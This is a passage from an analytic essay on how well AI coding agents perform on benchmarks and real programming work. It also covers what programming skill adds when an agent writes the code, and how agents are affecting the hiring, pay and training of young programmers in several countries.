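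Data from inside AI companies are a more serious challenge. Naam uses figures released by Google and OpenAI to calculate that models reach 80% success on internal work only for tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Projections from METR's benchmark for the same success rate are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

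Part of that gap arises because METR times general programmers, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field may work up to ten times as fast. Dividing by ten leaves a gap of about three to four times, and the messiness of real work could account for much of it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a similar weakness in six models that Epoch AI tested on tasks from its own work, none of which met the standard it sets for employees. Most benchmarks in this field give the agent a complete specification and a clear test of success, so their results apply best to work already defined that well.

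By late 2026, skilled programmers would usually have an agent too. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others did in eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6. Completion times measured for people using one model can therefore be out of date when the next model appears.

Epoch AI's estimate for gotree assumes an engineer working without AI. This is useful for measuring the task's difficulty, but few customers still face a choice between such an engineer and an agent. A more realistic alternative is a programmer who directs the same agent. If the programmer spent ten hours on gotree at $100 an hour and the model again cost $251, the total would be $1,251, about five times the cost of the agent alone. The programmer could also notice and fix the one test failure in the agent's version.

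### One hour against a year

In January 2026, Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, wrote on X that Claude Code had produced in an hour what Google's team had built over the previous year. The system coordinated many AI agents across several machines. Many readers took her post to mean that an agent had done a year of a team's work in an hour.

Dogan's later posts give a different account, in which the team had built several versions during the year, each with drawbacks, and had not settled on one. Dogan gave Claude Code a short description based on the ideas that had survived, and it wrote what Dogan called a toy version, useful as a starting point but not ready for production. Dogan was still impressed, partly because the model made good design suggestions that Dogan hadn't asked for.

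The year and the hour therefore cover different work. The year included finding out which designs failed and getting people to agree on the alternatives, while the hour began after most of those lessons were available and ended before anyone had made the system reliable enough for other teams to depend on. A fair comparison would be between the agent's hour and the time Dogan would have needed to write the same toy version by hand from the same description. That might have been days or a few weeks for an experienced engineer, so the agent probably still saved a lot of time, but far less than a year.

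The mistake is easy to repeat with any agent-built program, because a prototype and a finished product can look identical in a demonstration. Most of the Shopify clones in Mercor's tests would have seemed to work until two customers bought the last item at the same time. A programmer's estimate for "a shop like Shopify" normally includes the work of preventing this error, so comparing it with the time an agent took to build the faulty version overstates the agent's speed.

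### Freelance projects with known hours

The Remote Labor Index avoids this problem by using complete freelance projects that professionals have already delivered. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released it in October 2025 with 240 projects. The professional who did each project supplied the finished files, the hours worked and the price. The projects took a mean of about 29 hours and a median of 11.5. People judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version in place of the professional's.

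The best agent at launch met that standard on only 2.5% of projects. This result is more than a year old, and the models tested are long out of date. It is also weak evidence about programming ability, because most of the projects are in fields such as video, audio, graphic design, architecture and product design. Game development accounts for roughly a tenth, and many of its projects need artwork and animation as well as code. An agent could write excellent software and still fail most of the projects because it can't check how a video looks or how a recording sounds.

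The average project in the index cost about $630, or roughly $22 per hour of work. At that rate, 80 to 680 hours of work on gotree would cost about $1,760 to $15,000, which is 7 to 60 times the $251 spent on the agent, rather than 32 to 271 times. Few freelancers at $22 an hour could rebuild a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, so the higher range is probably more accurate for gotree. A customer who wants a simple web application may well be able to hire someone at the lower rate.

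## What programming knowledge adds when an agent writes the program

Comparing an agent with a programmer as alternatives leaves out the person who tells the agent what to build and decides whether to accept the result. Knowing how to program could help that person even if the agent wrote flawless code, because writing code is only one part of programming.

### Six parts of the skill

The table divides programming skill into six parts, with examples from Zeeter, the small social network in Vibe Code Bench.

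| Part | Example | Does a single-prompt test measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to build | deciding whether a club needs its own network or just a mailing list | no |
| Specifying | stating that members may delete only their own posts | only where the prompt leaves gaps |
| Designing | choosing the database tables and access rules | partly, through the program's behavior |
| Writing code | programming the feed | yes |
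| Checking | trying to delete another member's post | only if the agent finds a fault and fixes it |
| Maintaining | adding private messages a year later | no |

A benchmark score mostly measures how well an agent writes code, because the benchmark's creators have already chosen the product and a long requirements document also determines much of the design.

In everyday use of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and when the work was finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. These figures come from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which used a language model to list the decisions in about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 and record who made them. The study left out runs in which a user gives the agent one command-line prompt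 and has no further exchange with it, so it describes people who stay involved.

### Experts and novices directing the same agent

Few studies compare people of different skill as they direct the same agent. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) called human studies of agentic coding "emerging but sparse". According to *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025), some earlier studies of language models in general found that programming experience helped people who used AI, some found no significant effect, and some found that AI hindered experts.

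The most careful comparison is a Zurich study, *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026), in which 100 students built small web applications by instructing Claude Sonnet 4. The students explored a sample application, described what they wanted, tried the result and asked for changes, without ever seeing any code. They also took tests of computer science knowledge, writing and general reasoning, and a grader scored their applications without knowing who had made them.

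Students' computer science knowledge correlated with the quality of their applications at r = 0.39, and their writing skill at r = 0.29. Controlling for general reasoning reduced the correlation for knowledge to 0.28, which was still significant, and the correlation for writing to 0.19, which was not. Knowledge and writing together explained about 21% of the variation in quality between students. Every student had completed an introductory computer science course, so the study can't show how people with no training would have done.

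Another experiment seems to contradict this one. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Half used an agent that edited their code. The other half used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write the program themselves. Students who had scored higher on a background quiz did better than their peers in the chatbot group, but not in the agent group. Novices who used the agent submitted code as accurate as the experts'.

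The difference probably comes from who wrote the specification. Balepur and colleagues gave their students a precise list of requirements, and about 79% of the prompts to the agent copied from it. The Zurich students had to put the requirements into words themselves. If this explanation is right, programming knowledge helps people say what they want, and is less useful when someone else has already done that. But the second experiment had only 27 agent users, which could also have been too few to detect a modest benefit from experience.

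Anthropic's data cover far more people but are harder to interpret. A model rated each user's expertise in the task, which isn't the same as programming ability. An accountant who has never used Python but knows which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert. A session counts as a *verified success* if the model judged that the user succeeded and found hard evidence of this, such as passing tests.

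| User's expertise at the task | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 15% | 77% |
| Intermediate or higher | 28–33% | 91–92% |

These figures compare sessions with similar kinds of work, subject and estimated value. Novices also gave up more often when a session ran into trouble, abandoning it without a line of code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

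Occupation mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. Anthropic concludes that understanding the problem matters more than a coding background.

The expertise gap may be less reliable than its size suggests. The model judged expertise and success from the same record, and one sign of expertise was the user correcting Claude more than Claude corrected the user. A session that goes badly for other reasons can therefore make its user look like a novice. Experts may also run tests more often, which produces the evidence that verified success requires.

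### Requirements that arrive over many exchanges

A common objection to single-prompt benchmarks is that real projects don't begin with a complete description. People discover what they want when they see a first version, and they change their minds. On this view, a high score is weak evidence that an agent can do ordinary work, which requires drawing out the requirements and revising the code as they change.

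*SWE-JOURNEY* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October on 13 models, using 30 tasks that extend existing codebases. Each task has about 20 parts, and the reference solutions change 768 lines on average. A language model, GLM-5.2, simulates the user and reveals the requirements gradually. It plays four roles based on records of real coding sessions: a non-coder, a product manager, a developer who is new to the codebase, and a software architect who knows it well. For 11 of the models, the researchers also ran a version with every requirement in a single prompt.

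| How the requirements arrive | Tests of new features passed, average of 11 models |
|---|---|
| In turns, from the non-coder | 21.8% |
| In turns, from the product manager | 28.4% |
| In turns, from the new developer | 34.1% |
| All at once | 60.3% |
| In turns, from the software architect | 75.9% |

Compared with a single complete prompt, the architect's guidance raised scores by almost 16 points, and the non-coder's vague requests lowered them by more than 38. The order was the same for all 11 models, with the single prompt below the architect and above the other three.

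With the non-coder, agents across all 13 models worked on the wrong part of the program in 72% of the turns in which they had settled on a place to change, compared with 23% with the architect. The results don't clearly show that asking more questions would help. Claude Opus 5 asked the user something in 55% of its turns and GPT-5.6 Sol in 19%, but they passed almost the same share of tests, 52.2% and 51.5%.

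The simulated users make the gap look larger than it probably is. The records contained only 27 sessions with non-coders, who kept stable goals about 3.5 times as often as the average user. The researchers nevertheless made their simulated non-coder change goals midway, because the role would otherwise have been too similar to the product manager. The simulated non-coder can also start out confident in a wrong idea. The product manager has stable goals and doesn't know the code, so it better represents a sensible customer. Agents working with the product manager still passed less than half as many tests as they did with the full prompt.

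The architect also has an unrealistic advantage. The model playing the user can run the hidden tests, and the architect's role is to check the work systematically and report evidence. Some of the 16 extra points may therefore come from knowing the test results. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't separate the effects of expertise, information and feedback.

Real Claude Code users outside software jobs came within five points of software workers, while the simulated non-coder scored 54 points below the architect. The two studies measure different things. Claude Code users chose their own tasks, and people who can't program may choose easier ones. A session counts as successful if the user gets what they asked for, even if the work has a hidden fault. Deng and colleagues gave every simulated user the same tasks and ran tests the user might never have thought of. The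 Claude Code results are evidence that people without programming knowledge can be satisfied with an agent's work fairly often, but weaker evidence that the work is sound.

### Experienced programmers with and without AI

Trials with professionals address the related question of how much AI helps people who already know how to program. The best-known result, now dated, comes from a randomized trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks in their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers didn't notice the slowdown, and on average they overestimated how much time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points.

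These developers knew their projects very well, and people with that knowledge can fix their own code many times faster than skilled outsiders can. The AI of early 2025 could therefore add little, and the developers still had to write instructions and correct its mistakes.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). The 47 new participants finished tasks 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect on speed.

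METR considers even these estimates unreliable, and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One wrote that they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take them 20. The trial therefore missed much of the work that AI helps with most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

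Later evidence relies on weaker methods. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that, in January 2026, seven METR technical staff did their Claude Code tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without it. METR calls this a soft upper limit on their real gain, since people with an agent also take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

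In a larger survey between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. METR employees, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

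By late 2026, experienced programmers very likely work faster with agents than without them, though the size of the gain is uncertain. None of these studies compares experienced programmers with novices, and agents could speed up both groups while narrowing the gap between them.

### Faults that passing tests can hide

Programming knowledge might matter most after the agent has finished, because a program can do everything its user tries and still be unsafe. Veracode (2026), which sells software for finding security flaws, tests how often models avoid four well-known weaknesses when nobody mentions security. In the October 2026 edition, 18 models wrote secure code in 62% of tasks on average, up from 56% in the previous edition. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol tied for first at 73%.

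The average hides very large differences between the four weaknesses:

| Weakness | What can go wrong | Secure code |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | attackers can break the method that protects the data | 87% |
| SQL injection | text that a user types changes a database command | 84% |
| Cross-site scripting | text that one user types runs as code in another user's browser | 18% |
| Log injection | text that a user types creates false entries in the program's records | 13% |

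In Zeeter, a cross-site scripting weakness would let a member publish a post that takes over the accounts of people who read it. A browser agent that publishes an ordinary post and finds it in the feed would see nothing wrong. Someone who knows about the weakness could ask the coding agent to prevent it, or test for it by publishing a post that contains harmless code. Veracode's results show what people get when they don't know to ask for this protection, but not how much asking would help.

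The figures call for some caution because Veracode profits when customers worry about AI-written code, and it recommends its own scanner as the solution. Its breakdowns also don't match its main result of 62%, since the averages it gives for general-purpose models (54%) and coding models (51%) are both lower. The breakdowns probably include older models, so the newest ones may score higher than 18% on cross-site scripting.

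### Code that has to change

Most software changes after its first release, and an agent's early decisions can make later changes harder. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* measures this with 36 projects that grow over a total of 196 stages. In one project, the agent writes a program that makes scheduled backups, and later has to extend its own code to skip files that haven't changed. At each stage, the agent sees only the current requirements and some examples, and it chooses how to structure the code.

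The benchmark measures *erosion*, the share of a program's complexity that sits in complicated functions. It counts the paths through each function, which rise with every decision the code makes, and calculates

complexity = paths × √(lines of code)

A function with more than ten paths counts as complicated. Suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, which gives 20 × √100 = 200, and ten functions with four paths and 25 lines each, which give 4 × √25 = 20 apiece, or 200 in total. Half of the complexity is in the one complicated function, so erosion is 0.5.

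These were some of the results on November 21, 2026:

| Model and effort | Stage and all earlier stages solved | Stage solved by itself | Erosion | Cost per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 0.56 | $3.87 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 29.1% | 0.70 | $1.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 0.70 | $0.99 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 0.47 | $7.91 |
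| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 0.50 | $4.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 9.2% | 17.3% | 0.70 | $2.53 |

The scores are low even for models that do very well on single-prompt tasks, as Claude Fable 5.1 does on Vibe Code Bench. Stricter grading explains part of the difference, since a stage counts as unsolved if any test fails. Agents passed the core tests far more often, in 69% of stages for GPT-6 Astra at its higher effort, so many failures must involve less central requirements.

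Progress has also been slower. The strict score rose by only seven points from Claude Opus 4.5 to the best model a year later, while the best scores on Vibe Code Bench rose far more over roughly the same period.

It is less clear whether messy code causes the later failures. In one run, GPT-5.4 had the lowest erosion on the leaderboard, 0.28, but solved only 9.2% of stages. Two other runs of the same model had erosion of 0.39 and 0.51, so small differences in erosion between models mean little. The leaderboard also gives only one erosion figure per run, which doesn't show how fast the code gets worse from stage to stage.

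Experienced programmers can judge code directly. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades changes by whether a project's maintainers would accept them. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's November comparison, with 49.1%. If the benchmark's grades match what maintainers want, someone who accepted every change from the best agent would often accept code that maintainers would send back.

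### Whether agents can take over the checking

Agents can already do some of this checking. A second agent can review the first one's code, and ordinary scanners look for the weaknesses that Veracode tests for. The fault that let Mercor's Shopify clones sell the last item twice is easy to test for once someone has thought of it. A company could give its agents a long list of such faults so that its customers wouldn't need to know them.

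But agents don't yet check reliably. In *TestSuiteBench*, even the best agent's tests missed many of the planted faults. In the Deng study, the 11 models whose reasoning the researchers could read also noticed a problem and then dismissed it without good reason in 4% to 17% of their turns. The strongest closed models were not among them and may do better.

Checking whether the program does what its user needs is harder to delegate to an agent. An agent can confirm that a payroll program follows the written rules, but it can't discover that someone forgot to write one down. Noticing the missing rule takes knowledge of the payroll rather than of programming, which fits Anthropic's finding that expertise in the task matters more than occupation. If agents keep improving, programming knowledge will probably become less useful for finding common technical faults before it becomes less useful for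 designing a system and anticipating what could go wrong with it.

### Learning to program while an agent writes

People have traditionally learned to check code by writing it. If supervising agents takes programming skill, and people gain that skill through practice, then having agents write the code takes away the practice people need to supervise them.

Two randomized experiments give some support to the first part of this argument. In early 2026, Shen and Tamkin published an Anthropic trial of how AI help affects people learning an unfamiliar programming library. Balepur and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI designed to complete tasks harms the learning of new skills.

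The tic-tac-toe experiment tested whether students understood the programs they had just made. After submitting their games, they took an unannounced test of 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a certain line changed. Students who used an agent had finished the game faster and more accurately, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the test, which researchers usually call a large effect.

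Everyone then had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The agent users' advantage mostly disappeared. They started with better code but understood it less. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse.

How students used the agent seemed to matter. Those who approved the changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who accepted changes without looking. However, the groups had only seven and six students, and the careful reviewers also knew more beforehand. Even the careful reviewers scored below the average for students who had written the code themselves.

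The students rated their own understanding lower when they used the agent, but they still preferred it. One asked, "What's the point of learning all this" when AI can build the program?

Neither experiment shows that skill erodes over time, since a student who can't remember a function that an agent wrote an hour ago hasn't lost an ability. To show erosion, researchers would have to follow people for months, including experienced programmers who have stopped writing code, and test them without AI. The developers who refused to work without AI in METR's second trial show how much programmers have come to rely on it, but their refusal doesn't show that they can't work without it.

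### Whether the needed skill is changing

The usual reply to the dilemma is that people will need different skills. Programmers once wrote processor instructions by hand, and few can now that compilers do it for them. Software did not suffer, because programmers learned to work at a higher level. On this view, people who direct agents need to describe a problem precisely and recognize a wrong answer, and they can practice both without writing code.

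The comparison between agents and compilers is only partly convincing. A compiler translates a precisely defined language and gives the same result every time, so programmers rarely have to inspect its output. An agent has to interpret ordinary sentences, and its interpretation can change from one attempt to the next. Until agents become much more dependable, someone has to check their work for misinterpretations.

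The Zurich study also suggests that programming and instructing an agent draw on some of the same skills. Its students saw no code, yet their computer science knowledge predicted their results better than their writing skill did. Learning to program may teach people to break a problem into parts and think of unusual cases, which would help them write better instructions. The study can't confirm this, because students who do well in computer science may differ in other ways that a short reasoning test doesn't measure.

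If that is the reason, students may need to write enough code to develop those habits, but not enough to become fast at it. They could also practice checking directly, for example by looking for faults planted in agent-written programs. Neither learning experiment tested such a course, so it remains unclear how much of a programmer's judgment people can acquire without years of writing code.

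## Pay, hiring and training of programmers

A useful skill can add little to a person's pay. Most office jobs require reading, but nobody earns extra for it because nearly everyone can read. Pay for programming knowledge depends on how many people can do the work and how much of it employers want, and AI agents could change both.

### Three predictions

One prediction is that coding skill will lose its scarcity value. In March 2026, a writer for the Indian newspaper Mint described making a first app, a browser extension that displays articles one word at a time, by asking an AI model for it. The article, *Amodei’s ‘exponential’ claims about AI are proving true*, concludes that making an app used to take coding skill and now takes a prompt in plain English. If that holds for most software, employers have less reason to pay for coding skill.

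Aslanyan (2026) argues in *The State of AI and Software Engineering* that AI has made code cheap but has preserved or increased the value of deciding what to build, judging whether it is correct and taking responsibility for it. Aslanyan expects routine programming to become a commodity and people who can design and secure systems to become scarcer. The book's publisher, freeCodeCamp, teaches programming, so it has an interest in this being true.

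The most hopeful prediction for programmers is that cheaper software will raise demand enough to keep them in work. In Clubic's *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA*, economists at HEC Paris and France's central bank say that an occupation exposed to AI can gain jobs if AI lowers its costs and opens new markets, though they don't forecast that this will happen.

| Prediction | Pay | Employment |
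|---|---|---|
| Coding skill stops being scarce | falls, and experience earns a smaller premium | more people without training do the work, whatever their job title |
| Value moves to judgment and design | rises for experienced programmers relative to beginners | fewer openings for beginners |
| Cheaper software raises demand | holds steady or rises | holds steady or grows, while the amount of software grows faster |

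The last prediction requires a large response from customers. Suppose agents halve the programmer hours in each project. Employment then stays the same only if customers order twice as much software. If programmers' time is half the cost of a project, and the price falls in line with costs, the price drops by just 25%. The *price elasticity* of demand, ε, measures how strongly orders respond to price, and it would have to satisfy

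(1 / 0.75)^ε = 2, so ε ≈ 2.4

A 1% price cut would have to bring in about 2.4% more orders. If programmers' time were the whole cost, the price would halve and an elasticity of 1 would be enough.

### Which tasks the agent takes over

In *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise* (2024), the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson explain pay by how scarce the required expertise is. In their example, crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but crossing guards in the United States earn a median of $36,370 a year and controllers earn $137,380, because far fewer people can do the controller's job.

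A job is a bundle of tasks, some harder to learn than others. If a machine takes over the hardest tasks, more people can do what remains, so pay tends to fall and employment to rise. If it takes over the simple tasks, the remaining work is harder and fewer people qualify, so pay tends to rise and employment to fall. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) found both patterns in four decades of US data on occupations. For example, computers automated routine tasks for both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, but *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) notes that the effects on pay and employment in one occupation were the opposite of those in the other.

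Agents that write code could raise or lower programmers' pay, because writing code is the hard part of some programming jobs and the easy part of others. For someone who builds simple websites for local businesses, writing code was probably the part that took longest to learn. Once an agent does it, the person only has to ask customers what they want and try out the result. Many more people can do that, so pay for this work should fall.

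Writing routine code is one of the simpler parts of running a payment system. The harder parts include deciding what should happen when two payments arrive at once and checking whether the system does it. If an agent writes the routine code, the engineer is left with a job that fewer people can do. Pay for that job should rise, but beginners lose the tasks they used to start with.

Official US projections fit such a split. Aslanyan reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment of computer programmers, a narrow occupation, to fall by 6% between 2024 and 2034, and employment of software developers, a broader one, to grow by almost 16%. But these are forecasts, and agents have improved a great deal since 2024.

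The model is also less helpful if agents take over the simple and hard tasks together, since people may then have little left to be expert in. New tasks could offset this. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) finds that new kinds of work create new expertise that employers pay a premium for. Building the tests that guide a team of agents, as Carlini did for the C compiler, might become one of these new kinds of work.

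### Young workers in US payroll data

The best-known employment figures come from ADP, the largest US payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed 3.5 to 5 million workers a month through June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by *exposure*, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could take on. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups had fallen by about 11% since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. In the other three it had grown by about 10%:

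0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace. Companies hired fewer young people, but fewer workers left too, so the figure doesn't mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

According to Polytechnique Insights, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen 20% from its November 2022 peak by July 2025. Diario de León's *El empleo juvenil cae un 16% en las profesiones más expuestas* reports that employment of more experienced developers held steady or rose.

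AI is not the only plausible cause. US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, and expensive credit discourages hiring. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic. Iscenko and Millet (2026) consider the AI diagnosis flawed, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such objections:

- To allow for interest rates, they compared occupations that are similarly sensitive to them. Employment of young workers in the most exposed group fell by 17.8 percentage points relative to the least exposed, almost the same as the 17.9 points without the adjustment. But the sensitivity measure comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss some of the effect on technology companies.
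- To allow for over-hiring in technology, they removed computer occupations and, separately, technology companies. The gap barely changed.
- They also checked whether exposed occupations were only giving back their pandemic gains. Those occupations had gained 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020 and have since lost 30, so 17 points of the fall go beyond a return to normal.

The over-hiring test shows that the pattern extends beyond technology, but it excludes developers, so it can't explain what happened to them. Openings for young developers may have fallen because of AI, the end of the hiring boom, or a 2022 tax change that stopped US companies from immediately deducting the full cost of software development. Diario de León describes another study, which found that US programmer employment has grown about three percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT than before it, and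 that a slowdown in the industries that employ programmers did not explain the difference. That suggests a cause specific to programmers, but the data would look much the same if companies had hired too many programmers in particular.

Two other results suggest that the true effect of AI is smaller than 19%. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the 18-point gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the young workers most and least exposed to AI was 13.2 points in the ADP data but 2.2 points in a much broader Census Bureau survey. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI caused.

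### Hiring in France and Canada

An October 2026 study by economists at the Banque de France and HEC Paris found that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% between November 2022 and March 2026 in the occupations most exposed to AI, compared with 7.5% in the least exposed, according to ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026*. For developers and computer engineers of that age, the fall was 42%. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* reports that hiring of experienced developers also slowed, which suggests that part of the decline is unrelated to beginners' tasks.

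A 42% fall in hiring reduces the number of jobs by much less than 42%. Suppose a group of 100 young developers normally gains 20 people a year and loses 20. If hires fall by 42% and departures by 23% (the French figure for young people in exposed occupations), the group gains 11.6 people and loses 15.4, so it shrinks by about 4% in the first year.

To isolate AI's effect, the French economists compared nearly 600 companies that use AI intensively with the rest of a sample of about 6,000. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* reports that hiring of young people fared worse at the intensive users, while their total employment did not fall significantly relative to the others. The comparison is useful because higher interest rates affect both groups. But the economists don't claim to have shown a cause. They measured AI use only in early 2026, long after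 the hiring gap had opened, and companies that adopt AI early may differ in other ways.

Statistics Canada reached a more skeptical conclusion in November 2026. Its economists compared hiring since ChatGPT's release with records going back to 2006 and found that it had mostly stayed within its historical range or continued an older trend. The monthly hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI could more easily replace. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* quotes one of the economists, Tahsin Mehdi, as saying that companies may simply have hired too many people during the pandemic.

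The figures for coding-intensive jobs partly support Mehdi. The hiring rate was above 5% around 2020 and 2021 and had dropped to 2.5% by the six months before ChatGPT's release, so most of the decline came before generative AI was in wide use. The rate has since fallen to 1.9%, a larger proportional drop than for young people in jobs with little exposure.

| Country | Measure for programmers | Period | Change |
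|---|---|---|---|
| United States | employment, ages 22–25 | November 2022 to July 2025 | −20% |
| France | permanent hires, ages 21–29 | 2022 to March 2026 | −42% |
| Canada | hiring rate, all ages | mid-2022 to mid-2026 | −24% |

Broader European data are just as divided. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that Germany's ifo Institute found 14% fewer full-time workers aged 20 to 24 in occupations highly exposed to AI than in late 2022. Eurofound, an EU agency, found no disproportionate effect on young people across the 27 member countries. In its data, the hiring rate between 2022 and 2025 fell by about 11% for people aged 15 to 29 and about 13% for those aged 30 to 49. The younger group is broad, so its overall rate could obscure a problem limited to people looking for their first professional job.

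### Pay and total employment

The ADP data don't show the fall in programmers' pay, relative to other people's, that would be expected if coding skill were already losing its scarcity value. Base pay, adjusted for inflation, has changed in much the same way in occupations with high and low exposure to AI. Among software developers, pay grew somewhat faster for those aged 22 to 25 than for older ones after ChatGPT's release, although the difference has since narrowed.

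Rising average pay for young developers does not necessarily mean the job market is healthy. Suppose half of a company's young developers earn $80,000 and the other half earn $120,000. If the company stops employing the first group, average pay rises from $100,000 to $120,000 without anyone getting a raise. A drop in computer science graduates could also raise starting pay while reducing hiring, so enrollment matters when interpreting both figures. Base pay excludes bonuses and company shares, which can be a large part of a developer's income.

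Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the two effects in Autor and Thompson's model may cancel out, or that pay adjusts slowly. Employers rarely cut salaries, so they may respond first by hiring fewer people.

The evidence on demand is mixed. In Canada, Redim reports that coding-intensive employment grew between November 2022 and December 2025, but people aged 30 to 49 got most of the new jobs and employment under 30 stagnated. In the United States and France, Insee (2026), the French statistics office, found signs that employment in the computer programming industry fell over two years while the value of its output rose. The growth in output was too small to offset the drop in workers needed per unit of output, whether AI or something else caused that drop.

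Hiring so far best fits the prediction that programmers' work will shift toward judgment and design, because beginners have lost openings and experienced workers mostly have not. The prediction also implies that experienced programmers' pay will rise, but there has been no clear rise yet.

### Fewer beginners now, fewer experts later

Companies have long trained programmers by giving beginners simple work and having experienced colleagues review it. If an agent does the simple work, beginners take longer to contribute more than they cost the company. Journal du Net quotes Pierre Maoui, an engineering executive at Qwarry, as saying in 2025 that hiring a junior developer amounted to philanthropy.

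A company that pays to train beginners may also benefit its competitors, because the trained developers can leave. Any one company can save money by hiring only experienced people, but the whole industry can't. If France hired 42% fewer young developers every year and the same share stayed in the profession, each year's hires would produce 42% fewer developers with ten years' experience. Their pay might rise just because there were fewer of them.

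Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer a possible reason why beginners are more vulnerable. Formal education mostly teaches *codified* knowledge, which people can write down and a model can learn from text. *Tacit* knowledge comes from experience, such as seeing a system fail. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. The result for codified knowledge is no longer significant after adjusting for college education, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two.

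This would favor computer science courses that include supervised work on real systems over courses that mainly teach the rules of a programming language. But a student who starts a degree now will graduate around 2030, and the shortage of experienced developers will matter less if agents can also do their work by then.

### Why a benchmark score is not a price

Employers have to use an agent and benefit from it before it can reduce the value of programming skill, so a 90% benchmark score doesn't imply a 90% drop in that value. Genre and Parpais (2026) report that 67% of French companies with at least 20 employees used generative AI in early 2026, but only 31% of those users had seen productivity gains, or about a fifth of all companies that size. They also report that 38% named a lack of uses as the main obstacle to using it more.

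Programmers also do work that single-prompt benchmarks mostly leave out. If writing code takes 30% of the week and an agent reduces that to zero, the programmer can finish at most 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.4 times as much work.

Extra code doesn't always become software that people use, either. Aslanyan cites a study of more than 100,000 developers in which a 180% increase in saved code changes led to only 30% more software releases and no measurable increase in use. Something other than writing code, perhaps review or a lack of customers, limited these projects.

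Someone also has to be responsible for mistakes. A failed benchmark task harms no one, but a shop that sells its last item twice has to refund a customer, and a fault in medical software can injure a patient. Aslanyan points out that some regulated industries legally require a licensed person's signature. That requirement remains when benchmark scores improve, though a more capable model may reduce the time the person needs before signing.

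The timing of the job losses shows that scores and employment are only loosely connected. By July 2025, employment of young US developers had already fallen by 20%. Even GPT-5.1, a leading model four months later, does poorly on Vibe Code Bench, so agents that reliably build whole applications cannot have caused that fall. Simpler coding assistants and employers' expectations of what AI would soon do may have contributed. The newest US, French and Canadian figures end between March and August 2026, before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra came out, so they give almost no indication of how employers will respond to agents that score around 90%.
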